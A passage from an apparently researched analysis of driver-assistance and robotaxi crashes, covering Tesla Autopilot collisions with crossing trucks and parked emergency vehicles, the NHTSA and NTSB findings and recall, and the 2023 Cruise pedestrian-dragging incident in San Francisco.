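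The missing class cannot fully explain the crash. The NTSB notes that, with the cruise control on, AEB could also respond to an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. The Verge's *Tesla and Mobileye disagree on lack of emergency braking* reports that, soon after the crash became public, Mobileye said its AEB systems were not designed to recognise a "lateral turn across path". Tesla answered that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for any interruption of the ground plane that matched a consistent radar signature.

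If Tesla's description is right, an unfamiliar shape did not by itself rule out braking. Either one of the sensors did not register the truck as an obstacle of any kind, or the software did not match the two detections. The trailer's height may also have contributed, since the road remains visible to a camera beneath a high trailer, interrupted only by the wheels. Tesla did not offer that explanation, and no investigator tested it.

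NHTSA asked a dozen other manufacturers about their cars, and none had designed its automatic emergency braking through the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic, either. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when an artificial vehicle crossed or turned in front of it. An industry research project had reached a similar result in 2011, and its engineers warned that tuning the brakes for such cases could cause more false activations.

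NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because it had found no case in which the systems failed to perform as designed. The design did not cover a truck crossing the road, which was a functional insufficiency, as in Tempe.

### Could the camera tell the trailer from the sky?

Many accounts attribute the Williston crash to the light. This explanation comes from a blog post of 30 June 2016, in which Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). By the next day, DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) was reporting that the camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky. That goes further than Tesla's sentence, which also covers the driver and does not describe a camera fault. An outside commentary, *Man dies while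 driven by Tesla Autopilot*, gave two explanations together, that Mobileye's camera had trouble with white trucks against a bright sky and that its makers had not designed it for cross traffic.

Glare is an unlikely explanation because the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been following the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. Low contrast is harder to rule out. The sun lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera, and a sunlit white panel can be about as bright as the sky around it. The camera was also monochrome, so it could not use colour to separate white from blue.

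Nobody can check why the car missed the truck, because the best evidence would be pictures of the truck, and the car kept none. According to Electronic Design, it saved camera frames only around a collision warning or an emergency braking event. Neither occurred, because the car did not detect the truck. The eight images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

The NTSB did not adopt the bright-sky explanation, and its own finding explains the crash without it. Even a sharp, high-contrast image would have shown the side of a trailer, which the software had not learned to recognise. The Delray Beach crash is stronger evidence that a Tesla could miss a crossing truck even without low contrast. It happened four minutes before civil twilight began, on an unlit stretch of road, so there was no bright sky for the trailer to blend into. The trailer had reflective tape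 along its lower edge, and the car's forward camera filmed it crossing. Low contrast may still have made the trailer harder to detect at Williston.

### New hardware, same outcome

By 2019 Tesla had replaced much of the equipment that might have explained the first crash. Brown's Model S had one forward camera, a Mobileye chip, a Bosch radar and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors. The Delray Beach Model 3 had radar, ultrasonic sensors and eight cameras, three of them facing forward with different ranges and angles. Tesla and Mobileye had ended their partnership in 2016, and Tesla had switched to its own vision software. After Williston, Mobileye's technology chief, Amnon Shashua, told analysts that a supplier should not hand over technology without control over how it is used. Cheers and Gears, a car site, also quotes him as saying that companies should tell drivers to stay alert and explain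 why.

Tesla told the NTSB that the newer system's vision software "did not consistently detect and track the truck", in the NTSB's paraphrase, and that the camera and radar data never agreed on an object. Tesla added that its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

The word "consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck some of the time. If so, it did better than in Williston, where the data showed no sign of detection at all. But intermittent detection was of little use to a system that required a match, much as the changing labels in Tempe did little to help Uber's planner. This account also comes from Tesla itself, and the NTSB had concluded after Williston that nobody could analyse or verify such data without the manufacturer's help.

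In the blog post, quoted by the University of Waterloo, Tesla attributed Brown's death partly to "the extremely rare circumstances of the impact". A nearly identical crash less than three years later weakens that description, and so does its location. The five miles of US 441 around the farm had 34 side roads and driveways, and the farm's guards estimated that 100 large vehicles entered or left each day. Crossing trucks were not rare there, so they were an edge case only in that Tesla had not provided for them.

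The cause was not confined to one camera, chip or supplier's training images, because Tesla had changed all three by the second crash. In both crashes, the braking system was not meant to handle crossing traffic. The two crashes don't show how often the system failed, because there is no count of the crossing trucks it did slow down for. The Warrenton crash adds less evidence, because NHTSA describes the outcome but not what the car's software detected.

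### Who decides where Autopilot may be used?

If a system cannot detect crossing traffic, its manufacturer can improve the detection or keep the system off roads that have such traffic. The NTSB recommended the second option in September 2017, when it asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards so that drivers could switch these systems on only in the conditions they were meant for (Recommendation H-17-41).

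Tesla's manual already said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, meaning roads that drivers can enter and leave only by ramps. Neither Florida road was limited-access. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, wrote in a separate statement that US 27A is arguably a highway, so even a driver who had read the warning might have thought Autosteer was allowed there. He added that very few owners read the manual.

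The car already had the information needed to restrict Autopilot to certain types of road. It used satellite positioning, road data and speed signs to identify the type of road it was on, and it adjusted Autopilot's top speed to match. On US 27A, which the software classed as a "preferred" road, a driver could set the cruise speed as high as 90 mph. Tesla therefore chose to use road type to limit Autopilot's speed but not to decide whether it could run. After the crash, Tesla also began using road type to time the hands-on warnings, and it locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip if they ignored too many. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were clear enough.

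The other five manufacturers told the NTSB what they were doing or planned to do in response to the recommendation. Tesla sent no official reply, but it explained its position during the NTSB's investigation of a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020). Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control.

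Tesla is right that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided all three trucks. The two sides disagree about whether a manufacturer may count on that attention. The NTSB objected because of automation complacency, which it had also found in Tempe. When NHTSA closed its first investigation without identifying a defect, it still wrote that manufacturers have a responsibility to design "with the inattentive driver in mind". On that view, the phrase "as long as the driver remains attentive" leaves out the hazard that the restriction is meant to address, which is inattention.

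Restricting Autopilot to permitted roads would have kept it off at Williston and Delray Beach, and also at Warrenton if that highway was excluded because of its cross traffic. The restriction would not have made the cars better at detecting trucks, since AEB had the same trouble detecting them with Autopilot off. The benefit would have depended on drivers paying more attention when they had to steer for themselves. That seems likely, but the crash investigations could not test it.

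The NTSB can only recommend, so it also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify that manufacturers had put such limits in place. NHTSA (2018) replied to the Williston recommendations in a February letter, saying, according to the passage the NTSB later quoted, that it had no current plans for a verification method but would act if it found a defect. The NTSB's position hardened between its reports on the two Florida crashes. In 2017 it listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let Brown disengage from driving and use the system in ways the manual warned against. In 2020 it also listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system and NHTSA's failure to verify such restrictions.

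NHTSA's view also changed. In December 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled every model it had built with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system it allowed to operate so widely. But the defect in the recall concerned the driver's attention, not the detection of crossing trucks.

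In January 2020, the NTSB listed H-17-41 as open for all six companies, awaiting a response from Tesla and with an acceptable response from the other five. It is unclear as of October 2026 whether the agency has since reclassified or closed it.

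## Why did Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles?

Autopilot also failed to brake for stationary vehicles. Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas on Autopilot or cruise control hit police cars, fire trucks and road-maintenance trucks that had stopped on highways, often with their warning lights flashing. NHTSA investigated these crashes for nearly three years. It concluded that Autopilot's way of keeping drivers attentive was defective, and made no finding that its detection was defective.

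### Culver City

At about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A fire crew responding to a collision on the other side of the freeway had parked its truck diagonally across that lane, and a highway patrol car stood on the shoulder. Both had their emergency lights on. The Tesla hit the back of the fire truck at 31 mph. The truck was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

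NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a brief from August 2019, reconstructs the last 15 seconds from the car's data. From seven to four seconds before impact, the Tesla followed a large SUV or pickup through slow traffic at a steady 21 mph. The gap shrank from 45 metres to 33 because the driver ahead was slowing. Three to four seconds before impact, that driver moved into the next lane to go around the fire truck. Engineers call it a cut-out when a vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one that it had been hiding.

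Traffic-Aware Cruise Control no longer had a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set, which was 80 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a collision warning. Its automatic emergency braking never activated, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

The driver told investigators that he noticed the large vehicle change lanes but did not see the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device, but the driver said he was not using his phone. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. It detected no force on the wheel in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds but gave no warning, because between 8 and 25 mph the software waited ten minutes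 before showing one. Tesla had cut that wait to two minutes by the time the NTSB published its brief.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving. Tesla replied that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

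### Why a stopped vehicle is hard to detect

When a car travels at 65 mph, its radar detects every stationary object ahead as approaching at 65 mph, including road signs, bridges, guard rails and a fire truck parked across the lane. Ordinary automotive radar also measures height poorly, so it cannot easily distinguish a truck in the lane from a sign above it. To avoid constant false alarms, designers commonly have the software discount echoes from objects it has never detected moving. A car that slows to a stop ahead is easier to handle because the software was already tracking it while it moved.

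This is how such radars generally work. The NTSB calls stationary objects a challenge for every maker of these systems, but it doesn't describe how Tesla's software handled radar echoes from them.

If the radar echo is ambiguous, the system has to rely on the camera to identify the obstacle. Tesla told investigators that its emergency braking needed the radar and camera to agree, as it had in the truck crashes, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. A fire truck parked at an angle has an unusual shape, but the camera's data were not available, so nobody knows what the camera detected.

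A cut-out also leaves little time. Suppose a car at 65 mph is two seconds behind another vehicle, whose driver swerves two seconds before reaching a stopped truck. The following car is then four seconds, or about 116 metres, from the truck. It needs 86 metres to stop when braking at 0.5 g, the limit of the cruise control in the Williston car. That leaves one second to detect the truck, confirm it and begin braking. If the driver ahead swerves one second later, no time is left, and only harder emergency braking could stop the car.

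Tesla's manual warned owners about this situation, "especially" above 50 mph, but the Culver City car was doing 21 mph when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way. Judging from the recorded speeds, it was then at least 35 metres from the fire truck, and braking at 0.5 g would have stopped it in about nine metres. Lack of stopping distance therefore doesn't explain this crash. For two seconds or more after the truck came into view, the car still had room to stop, but it accelerated because it had not recognised an obstacle.

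Emergency braking could still have helped after the late detection. The car was then about 6.6 metres away and travelling at roughly 29 mph. Immediate full braking at 0.92 g, the rate police measured with the Uber car in Tempe, would have cut the impact speed to about 16 mph.

Other manufacturers' cars also had trouble with stationary vehicles. In a preliminary assessment of adaptive cruise control in 2018, the European New Car Assessment Programme tested ten models, including a Model S. Some tests used cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle. The NTSB reports that several models performed inadequately when approaching a stationary vehicle, even in some tests without a cut-out.

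Two months after Culver City, the same weakness contributed to a death in Mountain View, California, where the stationary object was a concrete barrier. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot drifted into the gore, the paved triangle where an exit lane splits from a highway. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the car was following the lines on either side of the gore as if they marked a lane. It hit the crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of the barrier, at 71 mph. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, and the driver did not try to brake or steer. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that another car had wrecked the attenuator 11 days earlier and the state had not repaired it, so it could not absorb the impact as designed. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) quotes Tesla as saying that the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view.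 If so, the car's forward camera should have had much the same view. Tesla later added a collision warning and avoidance function based on "driveable space". Judging by the name, it may depend less on recognising a particular kind of object.

### The crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 that injured 17 people and killed one. In every case the driver had Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control on during the approach. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares, road cones or an illuminated arrow board. The agency planned to examine how Autopilot monitored drivers and how well it detected and responded to objects.

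In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a stage that often precedes a recall. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the notice of that upgrade, covers sixteen crashes. The agency had added six crashes and dropped one in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic and had no lights on. A few of the sixteen involved road-maintenance trucks carrying crash attenuators.

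All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla's manual recommended for Autosteer. The road restriction the NTSB proposed after Williston would have left Autopilot available in all of them.

Where NHTSA had video, it found that the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in that time. In most of the crashes, the collision warning sounded only immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. This suggests that in many cases the car detected an obstacle, but too late to stop for it.

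On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, which is too late for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. NHTSA's statistics still include crashes with a late handover. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later letter to Tesla, the agency counted any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

More detailed data were available for eleven of the sixteen cars. None of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel leading up to the crash. Nine of the eleven cars gave no warning about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those gave none during that final use of Autopilot. So by Tesla's measure, most of these drivers were doing what the system required.

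NHTSA found much the same in crashes that were not limited to emergency scenes. It reviewed 191 crashes and excluded 85 because they had an external cause, such as another driver, or because the evidence was insufficient. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with cross traffic. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

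### Do flashing lights interfere with cameras?

Many of the original crashes happened at night beside flashing lights, so the lights may have made the vehicles harder to detect. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams et al., 2025) tested this idea on several cameras and detection programs.

Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights, first for 15 seconds with the lights off and then for 15 seconds with them on. They ran the video through four widely used object detectors: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the Civic, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores rose and fell, and for three of the four detectors they sometimes dropped below 0.4, which could be under a car's detection threshold. In one pair of frames, SSD's score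 went from 0.98 to 0.03.

The researchers repeated the test with six other driver-assistance cameras, five of them aftermarket models, and with a smartphone. SSD's scores fluctuated in footage from all of them. To check that the flashing was responsible, the team measured one set of blue lights with an optical sensor. The light pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at about the same rate.

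The effect of the emergency lights depended on their color. Across 14 flash patterns, blue lights made little difference to Faster R-CNN, which still detected the car with a score of at least 0.9 in 90 percent of frames. With red and blue lights, its score fell below 0.4 in 20 percent of frames. Darkness made the effect worse. In ten videos filmed as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest score with the lights on was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. None of the three trackers tested made up for the losses.

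Feldman and colleagues also built a partial remedy, which combines the original detector with a copy retrained on images of emergency lights and uses a filter to remove glare. On YouTube footage, it raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20 and their lowest scores by 0.33.

These findings don't show that flashing lights caused the Tesla crashes. The team had Tesla's camera but not its detection software, and acknowledged that the real cause might be different. The losses were also intermittent. During an eight-second approach, a car's camera would record about ten cycles of a light flashing 1.3 times a second, with good frames between the bad ones. The losses could delay a system that needs several good frames in a row, or that needs radar and camera to agree at the same moment, but they probably wouldn't hide a fire truck for the whole approach.

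The two 2018 California crashes point to other causes as well. The Culver City crash happened in daylight, when glare from emergency lights has the least effect, and the Mountain View report does not mention flashing lights at the barrier. Glare is best treated as a possible aggravating factor in the night-time crashes. In WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, an NHTSA spokesperson said the agency knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights "under certain circumstances".

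In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates the company had made to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. The agency has not published an assessment of how well the updates worked.

### What the full investigation found

Before closing its engineering analysis in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Analysts used onboard video, event data recorders and logs to study the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022. For the 510 crashes from the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

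NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of the crashes because Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault, there was too little data, or they fell outside the investigation for other reasons. The remaining 467 fall into three groups. In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, and the car left its lane. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

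The 211 crashes include the emergency-scene crashes, but also the Warrenton truck crash and one in North Carolina in which a Model Y seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA's totals don't show how many of the vehicles hit were emergency vehicles. They also don't give a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla's cars do not report every crash.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, analysts could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view.

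| Time hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 290 metres or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 145 to 290 metres |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 58 to 145 metres |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Less than 58 metres |

A driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.92 g needs about 90 metres to stop, or a little over three seconds' warning. The 59 drivers with five seconds or more, and some of the 42 in the next row, should generally have had time to stop for a stationary object. The times are less informative for objects that moved into the lane later, such as a turning truck.

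Few drivers used the time they had to react. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could determine the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

### Was it a defect in detection or in supervision?

According to NHTSA, in the frontal crashes the car first met something Autopilot could not detect or plan for, and then the driver, who was supposed to catch such errors, did not react. The agency placed the defect in the part of the system meant to keep the driver ready.

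That choice follows from the definition of Level 2 and matches the NTSB's reasoning about Tempe, where the board treated software errors as expected and looked at what should have caught them. NHTSA had good reason to think Tesla's checks on drivers were failing, since the crash data showed that people were crashing while meeting them. The agency also rejected the argument that misuse is solely the driver's fault, writing in its 2022 notice that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the manufacturer could foresee it.

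Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The Level 2 systems NHTSA tested from other manufacturers let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, which kept the driver involved. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver was not in control. It concluded that Tesla's design had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the car and what it could do.

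There is still a serious case that the crashes reflect a perception defect. The vehicles that Autopilot hit were large and often brightly lit, and they had stopped on the type of road Tesla recommended for the system. Analysts worked out the visibility times partly from the cars' own video, so in many cases the hazard was in the camera's view for several seconds. NHTSA found that drivers reacted late or not at all with every version of Tesla's hardware, and it took this as evidence of a driver engagement problem. But the same crashes also show that no version reliably detected what was ahead. Better detection would protect inattentive drivers without relying on them to respond to a warning.

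A finding against the perception system, however, would have needed a standard for what a Level 2 system must detect. Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, and other manufacturers' cars had trouble with them too. Tesla differed from other manufacturers much more clearly in its checks on drivers. Better detection of fire trucks would also not have protected the child leaving the school bus, whereas an attentive driver might have avoided both crashes.

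The evidence NHTSA published supports its finding about driver engagement, which explains why drivers failed to catch Autopilot's errors but not why Autopilot made them. The agency released no account of what the radar and cameras registered in the 211 frontal crashes, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved an object the car never detected, detected late, or detected but classified as harmless. The NTSB also wanted action on detection. After the Mountain View crash, it recommended that NHTSA expand its testing of forward collision avoidance systems, and NHTSA (2020) replied in a letter that June.

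### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

Tesla's December 2023 recall (23V838) covered 2,031,220 vehicles. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to add more warnings through a software update.

The remedy made five changes, none of which was meant to help the car detect a stopped vehicle. Tesla enlarged the attention warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It increased monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting on, overriding the steering would also switch off cruise control, and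 the car would slow noticeably.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, none of which caused an injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override of the steering. The remedy had therefore not eliminated any of the three types of crash, but judging whether it made them less common would require the miles driven, which the document does not give. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update.

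NHTSA had other reasons to doubt the recall. In preliminary tests with the camera obscured, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began the sequence of driver warnings. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update, so owners had to turn it on in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring after releasing it. It had issued separate updates for crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked it to justify leaving them out of the recall.

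By late January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The inquiry into whether the software works appears to be still open as of October 2026, about two and a half years after it began, and NHTSA has announced no result. Meanwhile, CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency closed an investigation of Tesla's remote parking feature in April 2026, a month after it escalated a separate inquiry into the company's Full Self-Driving software.

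## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag the pedestrian it had just struck?

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan Sentra were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A woman was walking against a "Do Not Walk" signal in the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped for about a twentieth of a second. It then drove another 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

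Unlike the Teslas, the Cruise car had nobody on board to catch an error, so its software had to work out what the car had hit and whether it was safe to move.

### Who investigated, and for whom

Most of what is publicly known about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise paid for. On 25 October 2023, the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permit, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports as a single document with the California Public Utilities Commission.

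Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the car's data frame by frame, but they relied on Cruise for the data and could not guarantee that it was complete. They wrote that they "did not identify any evidence" of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. In a blog post, *The Exponent Report on the Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman points out that this is weaker than saying there were none, since there is no sign that Exponent reviewed the source code. Both firms treated Cruise's wider safety practices as outside their scope.

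Cruise blacked out much of Exponent's report as confidential business information, including the calculated stopping distances, most of the description of how the software plans a path, and much of the analysis of what it did just before and after the impact. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise concealed even the number of cameras on the car. He describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants.

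Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, which would make their excuses less credible and their admissions more so. His own analysis is also limited because it relies on the same reports and assumes that the redacted passages don't contradict the rest.

### The sequence of events

The times below come from Exponent's analysis, and Koopman combined them into one timeline. He read the first two speeds off a graph, so they are approximate.

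| Seconds from impact | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.8 | About 15 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software drops its track of her |
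| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead |
| −0.41 | – | The software predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | – | The car moves off again |
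| 5.8 | – | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest |

### Before the impact

Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Cruise's software correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian. Lidar first detected her 38.3 seconds before the impact, when she was still on the pavement, and the software tracked her consistently until after the Nissan hit her.

Soon after she stepped into the crosswalk, the software predicted that she would cross the car's lane. The car kept accelerating from the traffic light, apparently because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but the car's speed more than doubled during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane.

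Koopman argues that this may have broken California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action necessary to protect them. The phrase "any other action" is open to interpretation. San Francisco police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian, and judged the driver most at fault.

Whether or not it was legal, the acceleration left the car less time to respond. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had stopped accelerating as she left its lane and held 13.5 mph, it would have been about 13 metres from the eventual point of impact when she landed, twice the actual distance. It could then have stopped in time even if the software had responded just as slowly.

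The pedestrian stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she appeared to wave at that traffic. By then, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, which happened 1.9 seconds later. But the software used those paths only to check whether she or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path. According to Exponent, it "did not consider the potential of a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian".

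This was a design gap, because the software had the information it needed but didn't use it. The gap may have been common in the industry. Dan Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the reports, quotes a retired industry executive who said that most or perhaps all automated cars lacked this kind of "scene understanding".

The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. Roughly halfway through, the Cruise software stopped tracking her. For the next two seconds it detected and classified her only intermittently, and for part of that time it registered an unknown object whose position it could not track accurately. The public version of Exponent's report doesn't explain why tracking failed. It may have failed because a body tumbling over a car looks and moves very differently from a person walking.

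As in Tempe, the software had lost the information that would have shown where the person was going, this time because her movement changed violently rather than because her label changed. Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. A person a vehicle has just hit a few feet away must still be nearby, even if the sensors can no longer track her. The Cruise software had no effective way to act on that fact, and the car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph.

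### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if its software had requested braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent's braking data are redacted, but the published speed and distance make it possible to check the calculation.

The braking formula used above for Tempe gives the deceleration needed to stop as *u*² ÷ 2*d*. For a car travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second) with 6.55 metres in which to stop, that is 5.2 metres per second squared, or about 0.53 g. Brakes also take time to respond. If they took 0.2 seconds, the car would travel 1.6 metres before braking and would then need about 0.70 g.

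That is hard braking, but less than the 0.92 g that police measured with the Uber car. Exponent assumed that a driver would need 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop from about this speed, which also implies roughly 0.7 g. The claim is therefore physically sound.

But this calculation allows no time for perception. The software would have had to detect her, judge that she was in the way and request braking the instant she landed. It actually took 0.53 seconds to issue the command, and the car lost only 0.5 mph before the impact. The same calculation for other moments in the sequence shows that an earlier reaction would have been much easier. All the distances except the one at her landing are estimates from the recorded speeds.

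| Braking requested when | Distance to point of impact | Deceleration needed with no delay | With a 0.2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 23 metres | 0.14 g | 0.15 g |
| She separates from the Nissan | 9.7 metres | 0.34 g | 0.40 g |
| She lands in the lane | 6.55 metres | 0.53 g | 0.70 g |
| The software predicts a collision | 3.5 metres | About 1 g | About 2 g |

If the car had begun to slow when the Nissan hit her, gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. By the time its software predicted a collision, no ordinary car could have stopped in time. Even then, braking at 0.7 g after a 0.2-second delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 mph.

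These figures contradict a sentence in Exponent's summary, which states that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. By Exponent's calculation, the robotaxi could have started braking more than two seconds after that impact and still avoided the collision.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. It appears to have compared the sum of these times with the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. This has the same flaw as the NTSB's apparent shortcut in Tempe, because it ignores how braking delays the car's arrival. Measured by distance, a driver who began braking at 0.7 g within about 2.4 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped short of her. Some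 drivers within Exponent's range would therefore have avoided her if they had seen the first collision. Exponent notes that glare or the car's windscreen pillar could have hidden it.

### Why the software inferred a side collision

Cruise's software had a separate collision detection system. When the car hit something, this system estimated what kind of object it was, which side of the car it had struck and how severe the collision was, and then chose a response.

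For the first estimate, the system separated motor vehicles and other large objects from vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. It counted any small or unclassified object as a vulnerable road user. Exponent therefore found that the missing "pedestrian" label made no difference to the car's behaviour after the impact.

The system wrongly classified the collision as a side impact because it had misjudged the woman's position. It determined the location of the impact from the object's tracked position just before contact. But the woman was lying face down, close to the front of the car, where the car's body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. With so few consistent detections, the recorded track did not match her real position and placed her beside the car.

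The system would have ordered an emergency stop for a front impact, and the car would have stayed where it was. It treated a side impact as less severe and responded with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car looks for a place to stop at the edge of the road.

A second location error then made the car move. It had stopped in the outermost traffic lane, beside a protected bicycle lane, so it met the location requirement for this kind of stop. But because Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, the software classified the car's location as unacceptable, and the car drove on.

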